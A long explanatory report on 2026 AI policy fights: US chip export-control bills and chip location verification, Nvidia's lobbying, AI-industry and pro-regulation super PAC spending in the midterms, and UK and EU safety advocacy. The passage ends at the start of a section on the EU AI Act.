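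The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. If Nvidia had 100,000 chips and American customers had ordered 90,000, it could have sold China at most 10,000. When American demand exceeds supply, the rule works like a ban. Opponents doubted that there was a domestic shortage and warned that strict controls would push foreign buyers toward Chinese technology, according to Mondaq.

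The AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026 would ban sales of the best chips and let Congress review sales of weaker ones. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, ranks chips mainly by "total processing performance." This is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's published speeds give these results:

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | Score | Treatment under the April text |
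|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Congress gets notice, because the chip's memory is fast |
| H200 | About 990 | About 15,800 | Congress gets notice, because the score is above 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | Ban, because the score is above 21,000 |

The bill would also ban any data center chip that scored 4,800 or more and was first marketed after January 1, 2026, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fall just below the higher limit.

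The Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees each proposed license for chips that require notice at least 30 days before approving it. It would have to name the buyer and certify that the sale would not help a foreign military or intelligence service. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January, Congress could pass a resolution blocking the sale within those 30 days. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

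Congress reviews arms sales in the same way, and none of the about 300 resolutions to block a sale since the 1970s has ultimately stopped one. Khawam argues that Congress's influence comes mainly from an earlier stage, when the State Department informally consults committee leaders and usually waits if one of them objects. The notice period alone would not guarantee similar talks about chips.

The April text would restrict China's access to chips, but it would also make it easier for approved American cloud companies to install chips in data centers in most other countries. The companies would have to keep control of those chips and keep most of their computing power in the United States.

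Chinese companies can still rent chips in other countries even if the chips are tracked and their sale is banned. A separate House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the Commerce Department's export powers to remote use of controlled chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict them too.

### How a chip could prove where it is

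The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The Commerce Department would choose the technique for verifying location.

One leading proposal uses signal delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster, so:

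maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, as long as nobody has extracted the chip's key and used it elsewhere. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. The method also needs servers close to the data centers, and it is too imprecise to tell whether a chip near Vietnam's northern border is in Vietnam or China. If smugglers disconnect a chip, officials learn that it is missing but not where it went. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a Chinese company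 were renting it.

The privacy objection is that the bill lets the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Foreign customers may not want to be in that record, even if the location check reveals nothing about what they are computing.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would make AI chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. Nvidia has also campaigned against backdoors and kill switches in chips. In the simplest form of location verification, the chip only signs random numbers. This gives nobody control over the chip, so it is not a kill switch, although any added code can contain flaws.

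The bill does, however, order a study of further measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could mean disabling them. The study would have to consider any new security flaws these measures might introduce. It could take a year, and the location requirement would already be in force by then.

### Who campaigned for the bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was the most visible of the safety groups. It promoted the GAIN AI Act in 2025, comparing advanced chips to a jet engine for the American AI industry, as MacKenzie recounts in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. In July 2026, ARI backed the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts together. Rocco presented them for ARI in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* as "protecting America's competitive edge in AI," an argument any national security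 group could have made.

National security conservatives gave the bills support that safety groups could not have provided alone. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the Chip Security Act in March. The foundation and American Compass, a conservative think tank, endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese scientists had complained of lacking computing power.

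Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has both commercial and safety reasons to support controls.

The bills' sponsors came from both parties. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Republicans Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga led the Chip Security Act, joined in the House by Democrat Bill Foster.

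### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia greatly increased its federal lobbying in 2025. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act that autumn as part of its defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill. Outsiders cannot check that figure because federal lobbying reports do not break down spending by bill.

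Huang argues that selling chips abroad keeps the world dependent on American technology, and many Trump administration officials agree. His company also has a lot to lose, since it earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China last quarter (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Days before the House committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online within two days of each other. Their posts used similar phrases, and two contained the same typo. The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Brian Mast, the Republican who wrote the bill, blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who paid for the posts, if anyone did. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

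By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defense bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Warren asked President Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. That month Senate Democrats also pressed Trump over export controls during his meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

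Huang kept his access to Trump despite a scandal. He resigned after news broke of his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore data center firm. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang says he knew of no such links and does not believe he gave her sensitive information. CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang* reported that the board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security were compromised. The board later reinstated him at Trump's urging.

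Nvidia has since voluntarily stopped shipping H200s to China. It also plans to require its foreign cloud customers to use software that shows where its chips are, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

### The defense bill in December 2026

By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills, and the managers of the Senate defense bill were planning to include them in a package of amendments (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

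Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed. He first supported them publicly on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The scandal may have helped, but the bills were already in the Senate's plans months before the hearing.

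The table compares versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its sources are Khawam for the House text, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) for the July version, and Faisal for the agreement.

| Version | Most advanced chips | Less advanced chips, such as the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Ban | 30 days' notice, during which Congress can pass a resolution to block the sale |
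| Senate bill, April 2026 | Ban | 30 days' notice, but no special procedure for blocking the sale |
| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Ban for 18 months | Commerce certifies that the sale will not reduce US supply or allow unauthorized remote access |
| Reported agreement, December 2026 | Ban for at least 18 months | 30 days for Congress to block the license |

The agreement also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, which Senator Dave McCormick had pushed for.

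All three bills became milder as they were revised. If the defense bill becomes law at the end of December, its 18-month ban would expire around the end of June 2028, almost seven months before Trump leaves office. The Chip Security Act would now allow inventory monitoring instead of location tracking. The MATCH Act would let companies such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, which an earlier version would have banned.

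As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

### Advocates who reject the race with China

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction think the argument for these bills is dangerous. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has called the competition to build superhuman AI a "suicide race," because if nobody can control such a system, it does not matter which country builds it first. The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," but none of its provisions would make American models safer.

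These critics do not necessarily oppose controls on chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the United States and China to monitor large collections of chips together, so that each can verify that the other has stopped dangerous training. Location verification could help, but only if China agreed to it and chips in the United States were subject to similar checks. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States.

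Supporters of the bills can reply that China has more reason to negotiate if it is behind, and that a larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. The second point depends on the companies choosing to slow down, which the bills do not require.

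## Spending money in elections

Lobbyists have to work with whoever wins elections, so in 2026 both sides of the AI debate tried to influence who won. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where neither side got the result it wanted.

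### The strategy borrowed from crypto

The AI industry's supporters copied their strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few candidates who wanted stricter rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who lost his Senate seat that year. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said afterward that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

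The advertisements rarely dealt with the industry. In important battleground races, crypto's super PACs avoided mentioning crypto at all (Fortune, 2024). They chose subjects that would sway voters, while other politicians, who knew where the money came from, could see the political risk of opposing the industry.

The strategy should work best on an issue that few voters follow. If a senator's position on crypto rules affects hardly any votes, even a small risk of facing a multimillion-dollar campaign gives the senator a good reason to side with the industry. The strategy should work less well once voters care about the issue, because a candidate can then win support by telling them who paid for the attacks. The industry's allies may also find its help embarrassing.

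In 2026, a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Data centers were a more immediate concern, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November.

Like the crypto groups, the AI super PACs usually ran ads about subjects other than their industry. The Texas Tribune described an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. The super PAC behind it spent about $747,000 on his campaign through late February, more than it spent on any other congressional candidate in Texas. The groups that favor regulation also ran ads in Texas under names unrelated to AI, such as Defending Our Values PAC.

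### The two main networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Axios reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

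The AI super PAC Leading the Future supports Democrats through its affiliate Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state AI rules, according to Common Dreams. The network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

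Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something better. Brad Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic in February.

Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which brought its total to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate."

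The restriction on Anthropic's money has less effect than it seems to, because when Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can use more of its other donations for elections. By the end of September, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It had enough from other donors to cover this without using Anthropic's money.

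The restriction also doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, the network's bipartisan super PAC. The PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed nearly all of the total to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, to which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

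Several smaller or more specialized groups also spent money in elections. The table's information on Meta's committees, and most of its information on Guardrails Alliance, comes from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

| Group | What it supports | Main known backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's super PACs | Industry-friendly candidates for state office | Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 |
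| California Leads | Candidates for the California legislature | Meta and Google | $10 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Strong AI regulation and workers' rights | Current and former OpenAI employees; John O'Farrell, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner | About $400,000 in hand at the end of June |
| You Can Push Back | Candidates who favor AI regulation | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire | $3.3 million in the Manhattan primary |

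Meta had good reason to concentrate its election spending on the states, because they have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. Federal totals don't include this spending.

The networks sometimes supported the same candidate. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption, a policy Leading the Future supports. Either at least one network had misjudged him, or both cared more about being on good terms with the likely winner.

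### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the race for an open House seat in October 2025. The district covers much of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future made Bores its main target. It argued in an early ad that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Unlike the usual ads, which were about other subjects, this one made AI regulation part of the campaign.

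By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and his supporters at Public First had spent about $600,000. Each network gave Transformer a poll that suited its case. The figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*:

| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
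| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |

Carson said that the attacks had put Bores in the lead. A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11 percent, which made Public First's poll look like the outlier. But both polls that had Bores at 11 percent had Schlossberg ahead, and Schlossberg finished a distant third. With so many candidates and undecided voters, none of the polls was a good guide to the outcome.

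Public First spent most of its money late in the race. A federal filing by Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) put its running total for Bores at $3.9 million on June 9, two weeks before the primary. It spent about three-quarters of its final total of $15.03 million after that date.

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Lasher, also a state assemblymember, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. He had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

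Leading the Future had defeated Bores, the sponsor of a law it disliked, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. The network did not publicly celebrate, which Nathan Calvin of Encode took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible for the result, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. A simpler explanation is that Lasher's views on AI left it little to celebrate. Calvin also said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be right, but by the end Bores also had a lot of friendly advertising.

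Public First got worse results for its money. Its Democratic super PAC spent about 81 percent of its election budget on a candidate who lost to someone with similar views on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, said the network had wanted to be able to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion."

Both networks also wanted to send a message to other politicians, but the result there is less clear. A legislator considering an AI safety bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million in attacks, and has also seen the safety side spend more than twice that in defense. But Jobs and Democracy PAC had only $670,390 left at the end of September, so it could not have done the same for anyone else that autumn without new donations.

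Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had faced industry pressure, won his state Senate primary on the same day after openly criticizing AI super PACs. The White House had opposed his AI transparency bill. He said he would keep working on AI policy in the state Senate.

### Why the totals for the race differ

News reports put AI spending on Bores at from $21.3 million to more than $29 million. Most of the difference comes from which committees they counted, but the reports also conflict on Jobs and Democracy PAC.

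*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts spending by the two main networks at $21.3 million. WYSU reports more than $23 million for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are essentially the same two networks. Both totals include about $8.1 million from Leading the Future. The difference probably comes from the figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC. The tracking site Tech Influence Watch listed $13 million for it in August, while Transformer's tracker, which uses federal filings, listed $15.03 million as of December 1. The higher figure is better because it uses later data.

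| Committee | Position on Bores | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against | $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $15.03 million |
| *The two main networks* | | *$23.1 million* |
| You Can Push Back | For | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million by early June |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | $0.29 million |
| *All of these committees* | | *$27.3 million* |

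The figure for Dream NYC, a smaller committee, is from an earlier version of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The final line matches Rogelberg's total of $27 million. WYSU's figure of more than $29 million also includes other technology groups.

AI groups spent about $19.2 million supporting Bores and $8.1 million opposing him, so the common account that industry spending overwhelmed him is misleading, whichever total is right. After losing, Bores said a few oligarchs had spent "over $10 million" to make an example of the race, but he didn't mention the larger sum spent to support him.

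### The rest of the elections

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, with 42 percent of it going to the Manhattan race. By late June, committees that favored regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by those that favored lighter rules, although the industry had seemed likely to dominate based on fundraising totals.

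Primaries are an efficient place to spend money because few people vote in them and, in safe districts, they decide who goes to Congress. In Texas, American Mission concentrated on open Republican seats, and three of its candidates won their nominations. The results were worse in Illinois, where AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on the Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

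The networks then largely stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The advantages of spending in primaries also explain part of the pattern, but not why Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

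Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Graham's link to the industry became an argument against her, which is the kind of response that Fairshake's strategy is supposed to avoid.

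The table shows how the main AI groups did in competitive races that news organizations had called by November 4, using White's figures except where noted.

| Race | Group and spending | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million (or $4.8 million, from Stan) for Graham | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
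| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques, in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won |

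By this count, Leading the Future's side won neither of its two races in November, and Public First's won two of three. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But these are very few races, and party explains the results better than AI does. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, and Ricketts was the only Republican in the table to win, so Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's involvement. Another group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

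### Why a high win rate means little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side.

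A committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats. If it wins 10 of 20 close races and sends small checks to 80 candidates who are certain to win, its record is 90 out of 100, even though it won only half the races where its money could have mattered. The same caution applies to AI groups. Think Big spent about $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democratic incumbent in New York, according to White's publication, Citation Needed. Torres won in November, but forecasters had rated the district solidly Democratic.

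Ratings of the November election can also understate how competitive a race was. The Manhattan seat was safe for Democrats, but its primary was one of the hardest-fought of the year. Judging a committee's record requires knowing how close each contest was when the committee spent its money.

Donors may gain influence even by supporting a candidate who is sure to win. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and may be afraid of angering it. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, was more skeptical, saying that the AI groups were mainly electing people who already agreed with them and that new members of Congress might have little influence.

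Election spending is valuable mainly because legislators fear it, and crypto groups' results in 2026 weakened that fear. The groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. Legislators who took his 2024 defeat as a warning now have a reason to doubt the threat from crypto or AI groups.

### Whether Public First serves Anthropic

Critics of both networks see the contest as a business rivalry. White told WYSU that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Executives at the two companies fund opposing sides of the political fight. On this view, a safety group that takes Anthropic's money helps Anthropic get rules that suit it.

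Two of Public First's priorities could benefit Anthropic commercially. One is a law requiring AI companies to publish safety frameworks and test their models. Anthropic already does both, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does neither. The other is tighter export controls on chips, which Anthropic also wants and which would hold back its Chinese rivals.

When it made its first donation, Anthropic (2026) said that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The second point is a good reply to the usual complaint that large companies want regulation to keep out small ones. It is a less convincing reply to the concern that Anthropic wants an advantage over large competitors. Anthropic could face more scrutiny and still gain if OpenAI or Meta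 found the rules harder to follow.

A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would hurt it. In July the company said that governments should be able to impose civil penalties and ultimately to slow or block the release of dangerous models, presumably including its own. Yet in October it reportedly objected to the injunction power in the Senate's draft bill. It may have had sound reasons, but a company's interests and a safety group's could diverge over a provision like this.

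Public First has other donors, which gives it some independence from Anthropic. Anthropic had provided at most a quarter of the $80 million raised by June. Its July gift could have raised that share to as much as 40 percent, enough that losing Anthropic's support would weaken the group. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has asked Congress for binding government standards. If Anthropic opposes those standards in the next Congress, Public First will have to decide whether to fund candidates who support them.

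## Campaigning in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British election law limits a campaign group to spending about £760,000 across the UK on influencing how people vote in the year before a general election. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent roughly fifteen times that supporting Alex Bores in the Manhattan primary. The EU has no super PACs either, so advocates in both places depend on persuading officials and legislators.

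### Who controls the text

The British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons. It decides what the House debates on most days, and party whips tell its MPs how to vote. Scott Wiener could take SB 1047 through California's legislature without the governor's approval, but backbenchers, the MPs outside the government, can almost never pass a bill without the government's support. They get 13 Fridays a session for their own bills. They can also propose amendments to government bills, as can members of the House of Lords. An amendment has a better chance in the Lords, where no party has a majority, though the Commons can reverse it.

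In the EU, the Commission proposes nearly all laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each amend the proposal, and negotiators then settle the wording in private meetings called trilogues. Party discipline is weaker than in the UK Parliament, and one or two members of the European Parliament lead the work on each bill. A well-drafted paragraph sent to one of those members can therefore end up in the law.

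After the final vote, officials write guidelines, experts write codes of practice, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the law. Large companies can assign engineers to this work for years, which few nonprofits can afford.

### The rules for advocates

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, does not limit lobbying spending as the American 501(h) test does. Its guidance allows a charity to campaign for a change in the law if that supports its charitable purpose. But a charity may not exist for a political purpose, make political activity its only continuing work, or support a party or candidate. A group founded to get superintelligence banned would therefore have to organize as something else, usually a nonprofit company, and go without charitable tax relief.

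The Lobbying Act of 2014 tightened spending caps and other rules on campaigning before elections, and created a register of consultant lobbyists. Groups must register with the Electoral Commission if they spend more than £10,000 on activity that people could reasonably see as intended to influence voters. The lobbyist register covers only consultants whom clients pay to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants, so companies' own lobbyists and people who talk only to MPs do not have to join it.

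The EU's Transparency Register is broader, covering in-house lobbyists, consultants and nonprofits. They report their annual lobbying costs, their staff and the laws they try to influence. Registration is voluntary in theory, but commissioners and senior officials are not allowed to meet unregistered lobbyists. Nonprofits also have to name their main funders, which US law usually does not require.

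### ControlAI's briefings and PauseAI's protests

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began emailing British politicians in December 2024 to ask for meetings. The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza and a coauthor, who disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

A ControlAI adviser briefs a politician on extinction risk, then asks them to sign a public statement. Later, the group asks supporting politicians to speak out and to propose debates and amendments. About three full-time staff did this work in Britain. By May 5, 2026, they had held more than 160 meetings and had the support of 125 politicians, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

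About 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI signed, excluding those who already supported the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many other supporters probably signed without a meeting. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI reports that recruiting became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who began introducing colleagues. British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to only an estimated 5 to 10 signatures.

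*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States combined. lgonza puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, apparently by dividing all 125 supporters by the membership of Westminster alone. Only 93 of those supporters were in Westminster, between 6 and 7 percent of MPs and peers.

The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems," but not for the ban that ControlAI wants. In September 2026, just over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

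The briefings led to two debates in the House of Lords. In the January 2026 debate, a peer urged the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A Commons debate took longer. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced that Lake, a ControlAI supporter, would lead a debate in November, although he had already planned to call for binding rules in a Commons debate in October (Mansfield, 2026).

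PauseAI relies more on public protest. Before 2025, its British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, the movement's largest protest so far. The branch also got 63 politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The branch costs only about £100,000 a year to run, so even modest results may be good value, but the protests do not seem to have led to any British bill or amendment.

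### The bill that never arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the aim but listed no bill. Ministers delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration. They delayed it again that June, saying they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In November 2025, a minister answering a written question in the Lords said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to existing rules that applied to AI.

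By the autumn of 2026, Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill," Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Narayan argued that Britain had too little energy and computing power to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

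On December 2, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safeguards before introducing its own AI law. Four days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law altogether. The table shows where the main proposals stood.

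| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The promised frontier AI bill | Set binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | Never introduced |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, from Labour MP Alex Sobel | Ban superintelligence, create criminal offenses, and make the government seek a global ban | Introduced September 8; the government opposes it |
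| Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency | Proposed in March; not adopted by the government |
| The government's own clause in the same bill | Let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems | Proposed in October |

ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and helped with his amendment. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. This is a good way to publicize an idea, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law, because they lack government support and debating time.

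Reynolds's main argument was that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed an AI law, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The concern is serious because the institute relies on companies' cooperation and most leading developers are in the United States or China.

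The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access to models, reports of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagreed about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop a model's release, and proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain wherever the developer is based.

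The government's own clause further weakens Reynolds's case. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion over companies anywhere in the world. A power to inspect and test is different from the duty Reynolds opposed, a general one on companies to submit to testing before every release, but companies that dislike British oversight could object to either.

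### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The EU already has the kind of law that Reynolds said no single country could pass, although the EU has a much larger market to bargain with. In April 2021, the Commission originally proposed regulating AI according to its use. The proposal set strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices, but none specifically for general-purpose models.

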